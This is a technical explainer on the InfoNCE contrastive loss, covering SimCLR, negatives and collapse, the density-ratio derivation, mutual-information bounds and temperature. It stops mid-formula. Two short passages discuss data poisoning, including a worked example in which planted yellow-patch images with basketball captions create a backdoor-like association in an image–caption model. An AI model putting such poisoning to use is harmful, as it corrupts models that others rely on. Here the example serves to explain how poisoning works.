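# The InfoNCE contrastive loss and its temperature: how positive and negative pairs shape learned embeddings

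## Learning embeddings from pairs instead of labels

InfoNCE is a loss function for training neural networks on unlabelled data. A loss function measures a network's error as a single number, which training reduces by adjusting the network's weights. In InfoNCE's matching task, the network compares one example with a set of candidates, exactly one of which is its true partner, and the loss is low when the partner gets most of the probability. Most versions divide the comparison scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The wider approach, called contrastive learning, underlies SimCLR, a 2020 method for images, and CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions.

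The encoder is a network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. ResNet-50, a standard image network, turns a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. These numbers act as coordinates in a space, and a good encoder places pictures of similar things close together. Ideally, the embedding keeps what later tasks need and drops the rest (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*). A classifier or an image search can then use the embedding instead of the pixels.

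Encoders are traditionally trained by supervised learning. People label each image, a network learns to predict the labels, and the layer just before the prediction serves as the embedding. Labelling is slow and expensive, which is why Dai (2025) seeks to avoid it in *Representation Learning via Non-Contrastive Mutual Information*. Labelling also limits how much data can be used for training. For *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta started from roughly 17 billion images in public Instagram posts and used an automatic procedure to select 1.689 billion of them, without annotation, for the main part of the training set. They also note that in fields such as histopathology and astronomy, images are plentiful but descriptions of them are scarce.

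Training without labels helps most when only a few labels are available afterwards. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, which introduced SimCLR, using ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. With only 1% of the labels, about 13 images per category, a ResNet-50 that learned from the labels alone classified 25.4% of test images correctly. The same network reached 48.3% when it was first trained contrastively on the unlabelled images. With all the labels, contrastive pretraining made no difference for a network of this size.

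### Two crops of a dog

These methods are called self-supervised learning. Uelwer and colleagues divide them into two steps, first inventing a target for each input and then using ordinary supervised learning to predict it. In contrastive learning, the target is which other example the input is paired with.

A positive pair is two inputs that the method treats as belonging together. We can make one from a single photograph of a dog on a lawn by cutting out two random crops, one with the head and one with the hindquarters and some grass, then shifting the colours of the first and blurring the second. Each random alteration is called an augmentation. One crop is the anchor, and the network has to pick out the other from a set that also contains negatives, which are crops from other photographs, such as a bicycle and a bowl of soup.

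Training uses only the fact that two crops came from the same photograph, which a computer can record automatically, so nobody has to label the photograph as a dog. If features such as fur and ears are the most reliable clues for matching the crops, an encoder that gets good at matching should also get good at representing dogs. The method also assumes that every other photograph is unrelated to the anchor, so it treats a photograph of a second dog as a negative.

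### One training step

SimCLR implements this idea with few extra parts. A batch, the set of examples the network processes before each weight update, contains B images.

Each training step draws B images at random and makes two randomly augmented copies, or views, of each, giving 2B views. The standard augmentation crops a random region covering between 8% and 100% of the image, resizes it, flips it half the time, distorts the colours and sometimes blurs it. The encoder then turns every view into an embedding, *h*.

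A small network, the projection head, then maps each *h* to a shorter vector *z* of 128 numbers. The loss is computed from *z*. Some authors count the head as part of the encoder and use "embedding" to mean *z*.

The program then computes the cosine similarity of the two *z* vectors for each pair of views and divides it by the temperature. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the vectors point in similar directions. Each of the 2B views serves as the anchor once and is compared with every other view in the batch, which gives N = 2B − 1 candidates. One is the positive, the other view of the same image, and the remaining 2(B − 1) are negatives, the views of all the other images. SimCLR therefore needs no separate search for negatives. At the default batch of 4,096 images, each anchor has 8,190 negatives and the step involves about 33.5 million distinct pairs, although the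 encoder processes each view only once.

Turning scores into a loss takes two standard operations. The first is softmax, which converts any list of scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score, which makes every entry positive, and divides by the total so that the entries sum to one:

p_j = exp(v_j) / Σ_k exp(v_k)

The second is cross-entropy, which for a task with one right answer is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to that answer. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

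In a batch of three photographs, the dog anchor has five candidates: the other dog crop, two views of the bicycle and two of the soup. Suppose the scores, after division by the temperature, are 3 for the dog, 1 for each bicycle view and 0 for each soup view. Softmax gives the dog a probability of 0.73, each bicycle view 0.10 and each soup view 0.04. The cross-entropy loss for this anchor is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If a soup view had scored 3 and the dog 0, the loss would have been 3.31. The loss for the training step is the average over all anchors in the batch.

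Finally, the program computes how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the encoder and the head slightly to lower it. It then moves on to the next batch. After training, the program discards the head and keeps only the encoder, because the encoder's output, *h*, is a better embedding for later tasks than the head's output.

ResNets contain batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity using averages over the images on the same chip. Both views of an image are processed on the same chip, so these averages contain information about which views belong together, and the loss can fall without the embeddings improving. Chen and colleagues prevented this by computing the averages across all chips.

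### Linear evaluation

A low loss shows only that the encoder is good at matching crops, so researchers need another way to measure whether the embeddings are useful. They usually use linear evaluation, in which they freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on its embeddings of labelled images. For each category, the layer computes a weighted sum of the embedding's 2,048 numbers, and it predicts the category with the highest sum. Training the layer uses softmax and cross-entropy again, with categories as the candidates. The score is the accuracy on held-out images, and random guessing on ImageNet gets 0.1%.

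Such a weak classifier can do little by itself, so if it separates spaniels from terriers, the encoder must already have put them in different regions of the space. SimCLR with a ResNet-50 scored 69.3%, against 76.3% for the same network after supervised training. A version four times as wide scored 76.5%. Chen and colleagues note that this matches the supervised ResNet-50, but the fairer comparison is with a supervised network of the same width, which scored 78.3%. The gap between the two kinds of training has since shrunk a good deal. Siméoni and colleagues report 88.4% for their largest model, against 89.3% for the best model trained on captions and 89.5% for a supervised model evaluated under a slightly different protocol.

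Details of the protocol vary. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes training for ten passes over the data at several learning rates and reporting the best result, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the layer for 90 passes. So differences of a few tenths of a point between papers probably mean little.

With contrastive training, labels are used only after the encoder is finished, which matters for data poisoning, where an attacker plants altered examples in the training set. An attacker who tampers only with the labels cannot affect the encoder, but can still affect the classifier trained afterwards.

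### What the negatives are for

Comparing each anchor with thousands of negatives takes a lot of computation, and it is not obvious why the loss can't just reward placing the dog crops close together.

An encoder can minimize such a loss perfectly by ignoring its input and returning the same vector for every image. The two dog crops then have identical embeddings, but the bicycle and the soup share that embedding too, so it is useless. This failure is called collapse. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), Grill, Strub and colleagues explain that a constant representation always predicts itself perfectly, so training an encoder to predict one view from another cannot rule out collapse. Supervised training avoids complete collapse because a network that gives every image the same embedding cannot predict different labels.

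Negatives make the constant encoder a bad solution, because any encoder that can tell images apart even slightly gets a lower loss. In the batch of three, the constant encoder would score all five candidates equally, so softmax would give each a probability of 0.2. The loss would be ln 5, or 1.61, compared with 0.31 for the working encoder. With 4,096 images, the constant encoder's loss is ln 8,191, or about 9.01, the same as for a uniform random guess.

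*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) demonstrated collapse in an experiment. Its method, SimSiam, uses only positive pairs. A small predictor network transforms the output for one view to match the output for the other, and a "stop-gradient" treats that other output as a fixed target, so no weight update flows back through it. With the stop-gradient, a ResNet-50 scored 67.7% in linear evaluation after 100 passes over ImageNet. When Chen and He removed only the stop-gradient, the loss dropped almost at once to −1, its lowest possible value, and accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level. The outputs had also stopped varying from image to image, which confirmed the collapse. Chance accuracy alone would not have proved it, since a training run that diverges also ends there.

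Other methods avoid collapse without negatives. BYOL (Grill and colleagues) trains a network to predict the output of a copy whose weights are a slowly updated average of the network's own past weights. It grew out of an experiment in which a network with random, frozen weights scored 1.4% in linear evaluation, but a second network trained to predict the first one's outputs scored 18.8%. BYOL repeats this step with progressively better targets. SwAV sorts images into clusters and forces the clusters to be about equal in size. Barlow Twins penalises correlation between the coordinates of the embedding, so that they cannot all carry the same information. VICReg (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) does this too, and also penalises any coordinate that varies too little across the batch.

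In the ResNet-50 linear evaluation results collected by Bardes and colleagues, these methods all score above SimCLR's 69.3%: SimSiam reaches 71.3%, Barlow Twins and VICReg 73.2%, BYOL 74.3%, and SwAV 75.3% with a more elaborate cropping scheme. Good embeddings clearly do not require negatives. These methods also depend less on large batches. SimSiam lost only two points when its batch shrank from 256 or 512 images to 64, while SimCLR, over the same 100 passes, fell from 64.6% at 4,096 images to 57.5% at 256, or to 62.8% with a better-chosen learning rate. Negatives do provide a simple explanation of why the embeddings don't collapse, which BYOL and SimSiam lacked when Bardes and colleagues wrote. In *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, Lee and Lee (2025) try to combine some benefits of both approaches, using the asymmetry of BYOL and SimSiam to bring in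 a contrastive effect without explicit negatives. They report stable training even with small batches and no predictor.

Collapse can also be partial. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, distinguish complete collapse, where all embeddings nearly coincide, from dimensional collapse, where they spread out but fill only a few of the available directions. They propose a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that this penalty can miss dimensional collapse. They confined batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates each to a 32-dimensional subspace and optimised them to minimise the penalty. The underlying statistical test accepted 90% of these batches as matching the target distribution. A larger batch made the test stricter, but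 checking more directions did not. Their replacement penalty uses the cosine similarity between every pair of images in the batch, the same quantity that SimCLR scores, and it rejected every collapsed batch that the original had accepted.

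## The InfoNCE loss and what it estimates

The loss in SimCLR's training step is one version of a more general formula. Take an anchor *c* and N candidates, x₁ to x_N. One candidate, x₊, is the anchor's true partner, and the other N − 1 are negatives. A score function f gives each candidate a positive number for how well it fits the anchor. The InfoNCE loss is

L = −E[ log( f(x₊, c) / Σ_j f(x_j, c) ) ]

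The numerator is the true partner's score, and the denominator is the sum of all N scores, including the true partner's. The fraction therefore lies between zero and one and serves as the network's predicted probability for the true partner. The negative logarithm of that probability (natural, unless stated otherwise) is the same cross-entropy as in SimCLR. The E denotes an average over many anchors and random draws of negatives.

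Most current systems set f(x, c) = exp(s/τ), where s is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and τ is the temperature. The fraction is then the softmax from the three-photograph example. Dividing its top and bottom by the partner's score gives an equivalent form:

L = E[ log( 1 + Σ_neg exp((s_j − s₊)/τ) ) ]

Here the sum runs over the negatives only. The similarities affect the loss only through the gaps between the negatives and the positive, so adding the same constant to every similarity leaves the loss unchanged.

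### A worked example with four negatives

Suppose an anchor has a similarity of 0.8 with its partner and similarities of 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 and −0.2 with four negatives. At τ = 0.1, the calculation is as follows.

| Candidate | s | s/τ | exp(s/τ) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.8 | 8 | 2,981.0 | 0.727 |
| Negative | 0.7 | 7 | 1,096.6 | 0.268 |
| Negative | 0.3 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.005 |
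| Negative | 0.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0002 |
| Negative | −0.2 | −2 | 0.1 | 0.00003 |

The exponentials add up to 4,098.8, so the positive's share is 2,981.0 / 4,098.8 = 0.727, and the loss is −ln 0.727 = 0.318. The second formula gives the same loss, ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹⁰) = ln 1.375 = 0.318.

The network ranks the right candidate first, but the loss is still above zero, nearly all of it because of the negative at 0.7. Without that candidate, the positive would get a probability of 0.993 and the loss would be 0.007. This one hard negative dominates because the temperature is small. At τ = 1, the positive would get only 0.30, and the negatives would share the rest much more evenly.

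### From noise to negatives

InfoNCE descends from a method for fitting models that assign a probability density to every possible data point. These densities must add up to one over all possibilities, and for a flexible model that total can be infeasible to compute. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) avoided computing it by training a logistic regression, a standard two-way classifier, to distinguish observed data from artificial noise. The classifier contains the model's log-density, and the unknown total becomes one more parameter to learn. They showed that the estimates converge to the true parameters as the data grow, and used the method to fit a large two-layer model of natural images.

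Noise-contrastive estimation classifies one example at a time as data or noise. The N-way choice came from metric learning, a field that trains embeddings so that distances reflect similarity, usually with class labels. The standard loss there was the triplet loss, which takes an anchor, a positive and a single negative, and penalises the network unless the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is by some margin. In *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective* (2016), Sohn pointed out that each update pushes the anchor away from only one class, and that late in training most random negatives already satisfy the margin and contribute nothing. People worked around this by searching for hard negatives, which takes a lot of computation.

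Sohn's replacement compares the positive with many negatives at once:

L = log( 1 + Σ_neg exp(z·z_j − z·z₊) )

This is the second formula above with plain dot products in place of s/τ. With a single negative it closely resembles the triplet loss, and Sohn argued that under mild assumptions the same embeddings minimise both losses.

Sohn also reduced computation by reusing examples within a batch. If every anchor needs its own set of negatives, 72 anchors with 72 other examples each require 5,256 passes through the network. Sohn drew 72 pairs from 72 different classes and let each anchor use the other pairs' positives as its negatives, which takes 144 passes. SimCLR reuses the embeddings in a batch in the same way.

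On photographs of 333 car models, Sohn tested how often a photo of the same model was closer to the query than any of 71 photos of other models. This happened 49.0% of the time with the triplet loss, 65.1% when a search for hard negatives was added, and 76.0% with the N-pair loss, which used no search. An ordinary classifier's embeddings reached 55.4%, although the classifier was slightly better than the N-pair loss at naming the car model (89.2% against 88.4%).

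### Contrastive predictive coding

The name InfoNCE comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their method, CPC, learns from sequences without labels. An encoder turns each short stretch of a signal into a vector z, and a second network summarises everything up to time t in a context vector c. CPC then uses c to identify the true z some steps into the future among N candidates. Van den Oord et al. argued that predicting the future signal itself would be wasteful, because an image may contain thousands of bits of information while a label out of 1,024 categories contains only ten.

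The score in their paper is

f_k(x, c) = exp(zᵀ W_k c)

where W_k is a matrix that the network learns, a separate one for each number of steps k. They call this a log-bilinear score, because its logarithm is linear in z and also linear in c. The formula contains no temperature, and nothing scales the vectors to length one. A temperature would in fact be redundant here, since dividing the exponent by τ is the same as multiplying W_k by 1/τ, and training can choose any W_k.

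Later papers often wrongly credit earlier work with the cosine-and-temperature version of the loss. Chen and colleagues, who named this version NT-Xent, short for "normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy", wrote that Sohn's paper and the CPC paper, among others, had already used it. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) likewise cites the CPC paper for a score with normalised vectors and a temperature. Sohn considered scaling embeddings to unit length but rejected it as "too stringent", because it caps the dot product at one and makes optimisation harder. He penalised long vectors instead.

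*Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (Kim and Kim, 2025) gives an accurate history of the temperature. In 2018, the CPC loss compared plain dot products, and Wu and colleagues added the division by a temperature. Chen and colleagues combined cosine similarity with temperature in 2020, and most papers since then have used "InfoNCE" to mean this version, NT-Xent. The loose naming is mostly harmless, but results about temperature do not apply to the CPC loss. The derivations below hold for any positive score.

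The CPC paper also includes an early experiment on where negatives should come from. The model trained on 100 hours of read English speech from 251 speakers, with one embedding for every 10 milliseconds and predictions up to 12 steps ahead. In a linear evaluation, a classifier then had to identify the phone, the individual speech sound, from 41 options. Only the source of the negatives changed between runs.

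| Source of the negatives | Phone accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixed speakers, current recording excluded | 57.3% |
| Mixed speakers, current recording included | 64.6% |
| Same speaker, current recording excluded | 64.6% |
| Current recording only | 65.2% |
| Same speaker, current recording included | 65.5% |

An untrained network gave 27.6% accuracy and a fully supervised one 74.6%. Among the choices of negatives, the worst result came when most were other people's voices. The network can then find the right candidate by recognising the speaker, so it has less need to learn which sound comes next. Changing the positives mattered even more. When the network predicted only two steps ahead, accuracy was 28.5%, barely better than no training, presumably because neighbouring slices of sound are so alike that matching them is easy.

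### Losses that are easy to confuse

Several related losses have overlapping names. In the table, v is any real-valued score, s is cosine similarity, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), and m is the triplet margin.

| Loss | Loss for one anchor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way noise-contrastive | −log σ(v₊) − Σ_neg log σ(−v_j) | Any real number |
| Triplet | max(0, s₋ − s₊ + m) | Similarity or negative distance |
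| N-pair | log(1 + Σ_neg exp(v_j − v₊)) | Dot product |
| InfoNCE (2018) | Same as N-pair | zᵀWc |
| NT-Xent | Same as N-pair | s/τ |
| CLIP | Average of two such losses | s/τ |

The two-way loss compares each score with zero, whereas InfoNCE compares the scores with one another. For the scaled scores in the worked example (8, 7, 3, 0 and −2), the two-way loss is 10.9, of which 7.0 comes from the negative that scored 7. Subtracting 7.5 from every score cuts the two-way loss to 0.96 but leaves InfoNCE at 0.318. A network trained with the two-way loss therefore has to learn the right overall level for its scores as well as the right order.

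A negative adds nothing to the triplet loss once it is far enough away. With a margin of 0.2, the negative with similarity 0.7 adds 0.1 and the other three add nothing. InfoNCE gives every negative some weight, though at τ = 0.1 the weight on the one at −0.2 is only 0.00003.

NT-Xent, the loss used in SimCLR, and CLIP's loss differ in which candidates they use. SimCLR compares images with other images, while CLIP takes a batch of B image–caption pairs and compares images only with captions. CLIP averages the loss for identifying each image's caption among the B captions and the loss for identifying each caption's image among the B images. Sohn had already mentioned a symmetric version of the N-pair loss that swaps anchors and positives.

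The loss can be quite different in the two directions. Suppose an image has similarity 0.8 with its own caption and 0.3 with one other caption. At τ = 0.1, the image's loss is 0.007. If its caption has similarity 0.7 with the other image, perhaps because it is vague enough to fit both, the caption's loss is 0.313.

### Why the best score is a density ratio

We can use Bayes' rule to work out what a network learns if it gets the InfoNCE loss as low as possible. Suppose an anchor c comes with N candidates in random order. One is its true partner, drawn from p(x|c), the distribution of candidates that go with c. The rest are negatives, each drawn from p(x), the distribution of candidates in general. We want the probability that candidate i is the true partner.

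If candidate i is the partner, the probability of seeing this particular set is p(x_i|c) times p(x_l) for every other candidate l. Before looking, each candidate is equally likely to be the partner, so Bayes' rule gives

P(i is the partner) = p(x_i|c) Π_{l≠i} p(x_l) / Σ_j [ p(x_j|c) Π_{l≠j} p(x_l) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by the product of all the p(x_l) cancels nearly everything:

P(i is the partner) = r(x_i) / Σ_j r(x_j), where r(x) = p(x|c) / p(x)

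Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The network's prediction has the same form as the true probabilities, with f in place of r, so the best f is proportional to the ratio r. This ideal score does not depend on N, so it is the same with one negative as with ten thousand, but the number of negatives affects how quickly and reliably training reaches it.

The ratio measures how much more likely a candidate becomes once we know the anchor. Suppose the anchor is a crop of the dog on the lawn. Fur might make up 1% of all crops but 20% of the crops from this photograph, and grass 10% of all crops but 30% of those. A crop from this photograph is more likely to show grass than fur, but grass has a ratio of 3 and fur has a ratio of 20. If a task offers one fur crop, one grass crop and a sky crop with a ratio of 0.1, their ideal probabilities of being the positive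 are 0.87, 0.13 and 0.004. Common backgrounds get lower ratios because they also appear often among the negatives.

This also helps to explain the speech experiment. If all negatives come from the same speaker as the anchor, the denominator of the ratio becomes the distribution of that speaker's sounds. The speaker's voice then raises the numerator and denominator equally and cancels out, so the score has to depend on something else. The choice of negatives therefore determines which features the network can ignore.

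The training pairs also determine the ratio, which is one reason a few poisoned pairs can matter so much. For example, a dataset might have a million image–caption pairs, 1,000 of them with captions that mention basketball. An attacker adds 100 images with an odd yellow patch, all with basketball captions. Every image with the patch now has a basketball caption, compared with about one in 900 images overall, so the ideal score for pairing the patch with a basketball caption is about 900 times the score for an unrelated pair. The attacker needed only 0.01% of the data because no other images contain the patch.

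The score is only proportional to the ratio, and the factor can differ between anchors. Doubling every candidate's score for one anchor doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss stays the same. We can therefore compare the scores of two candidates for the same anchor, but scores for different anchors aren't directly comparable.

### The mutual-information bound

The "Info" in the name refers to mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. It is the average logarithm of the same ratio over true pairs:

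I(x; c) = E[ log( p(x|c) / p(x) ) ]

The mutual information between x and c is zero when the two are unrelated. If c determines only which of 1,000 equally common categories x belongs to, the mutual information is log 1,000, or 6.91 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.

Van den Oord and colleagues stated that

I(x; c) ≥ log N − L

so a lower loss guarantees more mutual information. Their derivation replaced the sum over the negatives with its expected value. That makes the loss look slightly larger than it is, so the argument did not quite establish the inequality. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first proof without the approximation, with van den Oord as a co-author. The argument is short enough to give here.

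For any positive number y, log y ≤ y − 1. Take any positive function g of a candidate and an anchor, set y = g/r, and average over true pairs. The average of log g minus the average of log r is then at most the average of g/r, minus one. The average of log r is I. Dividing by r also turns an average over true pairs into an average over unrelated pairs, so

I ≥ 1 + E_true[log g] − E_unrelated[g]

Let g = N f(x₁, c) / Σ_j f(x_j, c), which is N times candidate x₁'s share of the total score. The other candidates are independent random draws. When x₁ is the true partner, the average of log g is log N − L. When x₁ is also a random draw, all N candidates are interchangeable, so each has an average share of 1/N and the average of g is 1. Substituting both averages gives I ≥ 1 + (log N − L) − 1, which simplifies to the bound I ≥ log N − L.

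In the worked example, N is 5 and the loss is 0.318. If that were the average loss over many anchors, the mutual information would be at least log 5 − 0.318 ≈ 1.29 nats. A collapsed encoder, whose loss is log N, would give a bound of zero.

The loss L can't go below zero, so the bound log N − L can't exceed log N, however much information the two variables share. For N = 4,096, that limit is 8.32 nats, or 12 bits. SimCLR's 8,191 candidates raise it to 9.01 nats, and each further doubling of N adds only 0.69. For the bound to reach 20 nats, N would have to be at least 485 million. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) notes that the shared information in natural images is likely to exceed the limit.

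Poole and colleagues observed this with two 20-dimensional Gaussian variables whose true mutual information they knew. With a batch of 64, the InfoNCE estimate levelled off at log 64, or 4.16 nats, while the true value kept rising. An older estimator, NWJ, applies the inequality for g above to one pair at a time. It has no such ceiling, but its estimates varied widely. None of the methods they tried was both steady and accurate when the mutual information was high.

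InfoNCE also underestimates the mutual information even when the true value is below the ceiling. Ryu and colleagues showed that, with an ideal score, InfoNCE approaches a generalisation of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are. When the true value is 2 bits, the estimate is at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64, although the ceiling is at least 2 bits in both cases. The proof in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) implies that the gap closes only in the limit of infinitely many candidates.

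A better estimator would not entirely remove the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if a method's lower bound on mutual information is correct at least 99% of the time for any data distribution, the bound it computes from n samples will almost always be at most 2 ln n + 5 nats. Here n is the total number of samples, not the number of candidates for one anchor. For a data set the size of ImageNet, about 1.3 million images, the limit is about 33 nats.

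Their proofs use the fact that for any distribution, one can build a similar one with little mutual information that differs only in events so rare that a sample of size n will often miss them. A method that uses only the sample can't distinguish the two, so if it must never overestimate the mutual information of the low-information one, it has to give a small estimate for both. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that a guaranteed bound needs a number of samples exponential in the mutual information, and proposes replacing mutual information with a different measure of dependence.

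These limits apply to estimators with guarantees. McAllester and Stratos also suggest one without a guarantee, the difference between two estimated entropies, and report that it gave realistic values in their experiments.

### Does the loss work because it maximises information?

Van den Oord and colleagues motivated their method by saying that maximising mutual information between the encoded signals extracts the underlying variables the signals share. Many later papers used this to explain why contrastive learning works. But mutual information is an odd target because any reversible change to an embedding leaves it the same. For example, a PNG file contains exactly the same information as the image's pixels, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bits.

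Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested this objection in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). They cut MNIST images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves, trained encoders to match the halves, and then used linear evaluation to measure how well the top half's embedding predicted the digit. For comparison, a linear classifier on the raw pixels of that half got about 85% accuracy, and small networks trained with labels got about 94%.

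In one experiment the encoders were reversible by construction, so the true mutual information between the two embeddings was at its maximum for every setting of the weights. Training with InfoNCE still raised both the mutual information estimate and the digit classification accuracy, so the improvement can't have come from added information. An encoder of the same design, trained instead to make the classifier's job as hard as possible, also had maximal mutual information, but classification was less accurate from its embeddings than from raw pixels.

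Tschannen and colleagues tested a second network that could be invertible but did not have to be. They started it close to the identity function and added the same random noise to both halves, so keeping all the information meant keeping the noise. The encoder became harder to invert as accuracy rose. It was apparently suppressing part of its input, which an encoder that maximises information should not do here.

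The most quoted result, that tighter bounds can give worse embeddings, comes from comparing score functions. Tschannen and colleagues tried a simple bilinear score, a score that passes each embedding through its own small network before a dot product, and a more flexible score that feeds both embeddings into a single network. With the NWJ estimator, the flexible score gave the tightest bound, as expected, but its embeddings barely beat raw pixels. The bilinear score gave the loosest bound and the best embeddings. The flexible score also produced weaker embeddings with InfoNCE, but all three scores came close to the ceiling of log 128, so those runs provide little evidence about the effect of tightness.

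They also trained two types of encoder until each reached the same value of the bound, either 2 or 4 nats. A convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns across the whole image, gave clearly better embeddings than a fully connected one. When trained with labels, the two did equally well. So embedding quality depended heavily on the encoder's design, even when the estimated information was the same.

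Their last objection concerns the negatives, which the proof above assumes are independent random draws. If the negatives depend on one another, InfoNCE is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information, and in a test with Gaussian variables it came out above the true value. Yet in the speech experiment, the best accuracy came from using negatives from the same speaker, which violates the assumption. SimCLR's negatives aren't independent either, because they include two views of each photograph. If the method worked because of the bound, violating the bound's conditions should not help.

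These are small experiments, on half-digits with small networks, and a linear classifier is only one way to judge an embedding. Tschannen and colleagues conclude cautiously that information maximisation is possibly a good objective but "clearly not sufficient". They prefer the explanation from metric learning, in which InfoNCE with a dot product is Sohn's loss. A plain dot product is a poor choice in the information view because it loosens the bound, but in the metric view it gives the embedding space a useful notion of distance.

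A defender of the information view can argue that training needs only good gradients, the directions in which to change the weights, and that a poor estimate of mutual information can still supply them. Poole and colleagues measured gradient accuracy on a toy encoder for which they could calculate the true gradient. Objectives close to InfoNCE gave the most accurate gradients when the mutual information and the batch were small, while NWJ-like ones were better when both were large. Van den Oord and colleagues had also found that training on a different information estimator, MINE, performed the same as InfoNCE on non-trivial tasks, though it became unstable on easy ones. This is a reasonable defence of InfoNCE as a tool for increasing mutual information, but it doesn't explain why the embeddings of reversible encoders improved even though the true gradient was zero.

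Another answer is that the problem lies in the estimate, and that better estimates would produce better embeddings. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* splits the total mutual information into smaller pieces, each of which fits more easily within the maximum that InfoNCE can estimate. Poole and colleagues left open whether maximising mutual information was a better aim than other kinds of self-supervised training.

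Ryu and colleagues tested the second answer fairly directly in 2025. To remove the arbitrary factor in the InfoNCE score, they added a "none of these" option with a fixed score to the task. Because the other scores compete with this constant, they have to be right in absolute terms. The method is called InfoNCE-anchor, where "anchor" means the extra option, not the example that needs a partner. On a benchmark of Gaussian data, digit images and text with known mutual information between 2 and 10 bits, the corrected loss followed the true value more closely than any of the other methods tested. It also helped predict which pairs of proteins interact, a task where absolute scores matter and plain InfoNCE is unsuitable.

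The correction did not improve the embeddings. Ryu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and ran a linear evaluation. Plain InfoNCE scored 65.98% and the corrected version 65.74%, a difference too small to mean much. A two-way noise-contrastive loss scored 61.69%, which suggests that choosing among many candidates matters. The experiment covers only one network and one data set, but it is the most important comparison for the information view, and the result does not support that view.

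Ryu and colleagues conclude that the useful part is learning the density ratio as a product of two embeddings, and that the ratio's exact size is unimportant. I find this more convincing than the information-based explanation, and it fits with Tschannen and colleagues' results on simple scores. Ryu and colleagues' conclusion leaves open why such embeddings should suit later tasks. A rival account addresses that question by looking at how closely positive pairs align and how evenly everything else spreads out. Having the right optimum is also not enough. Another loss that Ryu and colleagues tried, based on the spherical score from statistics, has the same ideal solution as the corrected InfoNCE but reached 4.33%, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising it.

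## Cosine similarity and why it needs a temperature

To talk about embeddings being close together or spread out, we need a measure of how near two of them are. NT-Xent uses cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is

s(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u·v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between u and v, so it is 0 when they are at right angles.

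Suppose the anchor is (3, 4) and the two candidates are (4, 3) and (10, 0). The dot products are 24 and 30, so the second candidate scores higher. The vectors have lengths 5, 5 and 10, so the cosines are 24/25 = 0.96 and 30/50 = 0.6, and the first candidate has the higher cosine. The second has the larger dot product only because it is longer. Doubling the first candidate to (8, 6) would double its dot product to 48 but leave its cosine at 0.96.

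In practice, a program normalises the embeddings by dividing each vector by its length, then takes dot products. Normalisation puts all the embeddings on the unit sphere, where the squared distance between two points with cosine similarity s is 2 − 2s. Ranking candidates by cosine similarity therefore gives the same order as ranking them by distance.

### Why normalise

Without normalisation, a network can lower the loss by lengthening its vectors, without improving their directions. In the batch of three photographs, the scores were 3 for the dog, 1 for each bicycle view and 0 for each soup view, which gave a loss of 0.31. If those scores are dot products and every vector doubles in length, they become 12, 4 and 0. The loss drops to 0.0007, although no angle has changed. In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola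 (2020) argue that normalisation is necessary because scaling up the features can make the softmax arbitrarily sharp.

Lengthening the vectors lowers the loss only where the positive already ranks first. If a soup view had scored 3 and the dog 0, doubling the lengths would have raised the loss from 3.31 to about 12. So the network lowers the loss most by lengthening the vectors of examples it already gets right. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa, 2017) described this in face recognition, where networks trained with an ordinary softmax lowered the loss by lengthening the vectors of easy faces. The paper's method fixed the length of every vector instead.

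Wang and Isola also give a geometric reason for normalising embeddings. A tight cluster on a sphere forms a cap, and a single flat cut separates a cap from the rest of the sphere, so a linear classifier should work well on clustered unit vectors. In ordinary flat space, no single flat cut can separate a cluster from others that surround it. The argument is weaker for SimCLR, because it normalises the head's output, *z*, but runs linear evaluation on the encoder's output, *h*.

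### Why cosine alone is not enough

Normalisation creates a problem of its own, because softmax needs large gaps between scores to give one candidate most of the probability, and two cosines can never differ by more than 2. Suppose an encoder does its job perfectly, with the positive at similarity 1 and 4,095 negatives at 0. The positive's probability is

p = e^(1/τ) / (e^(1/τ) + 4,095)

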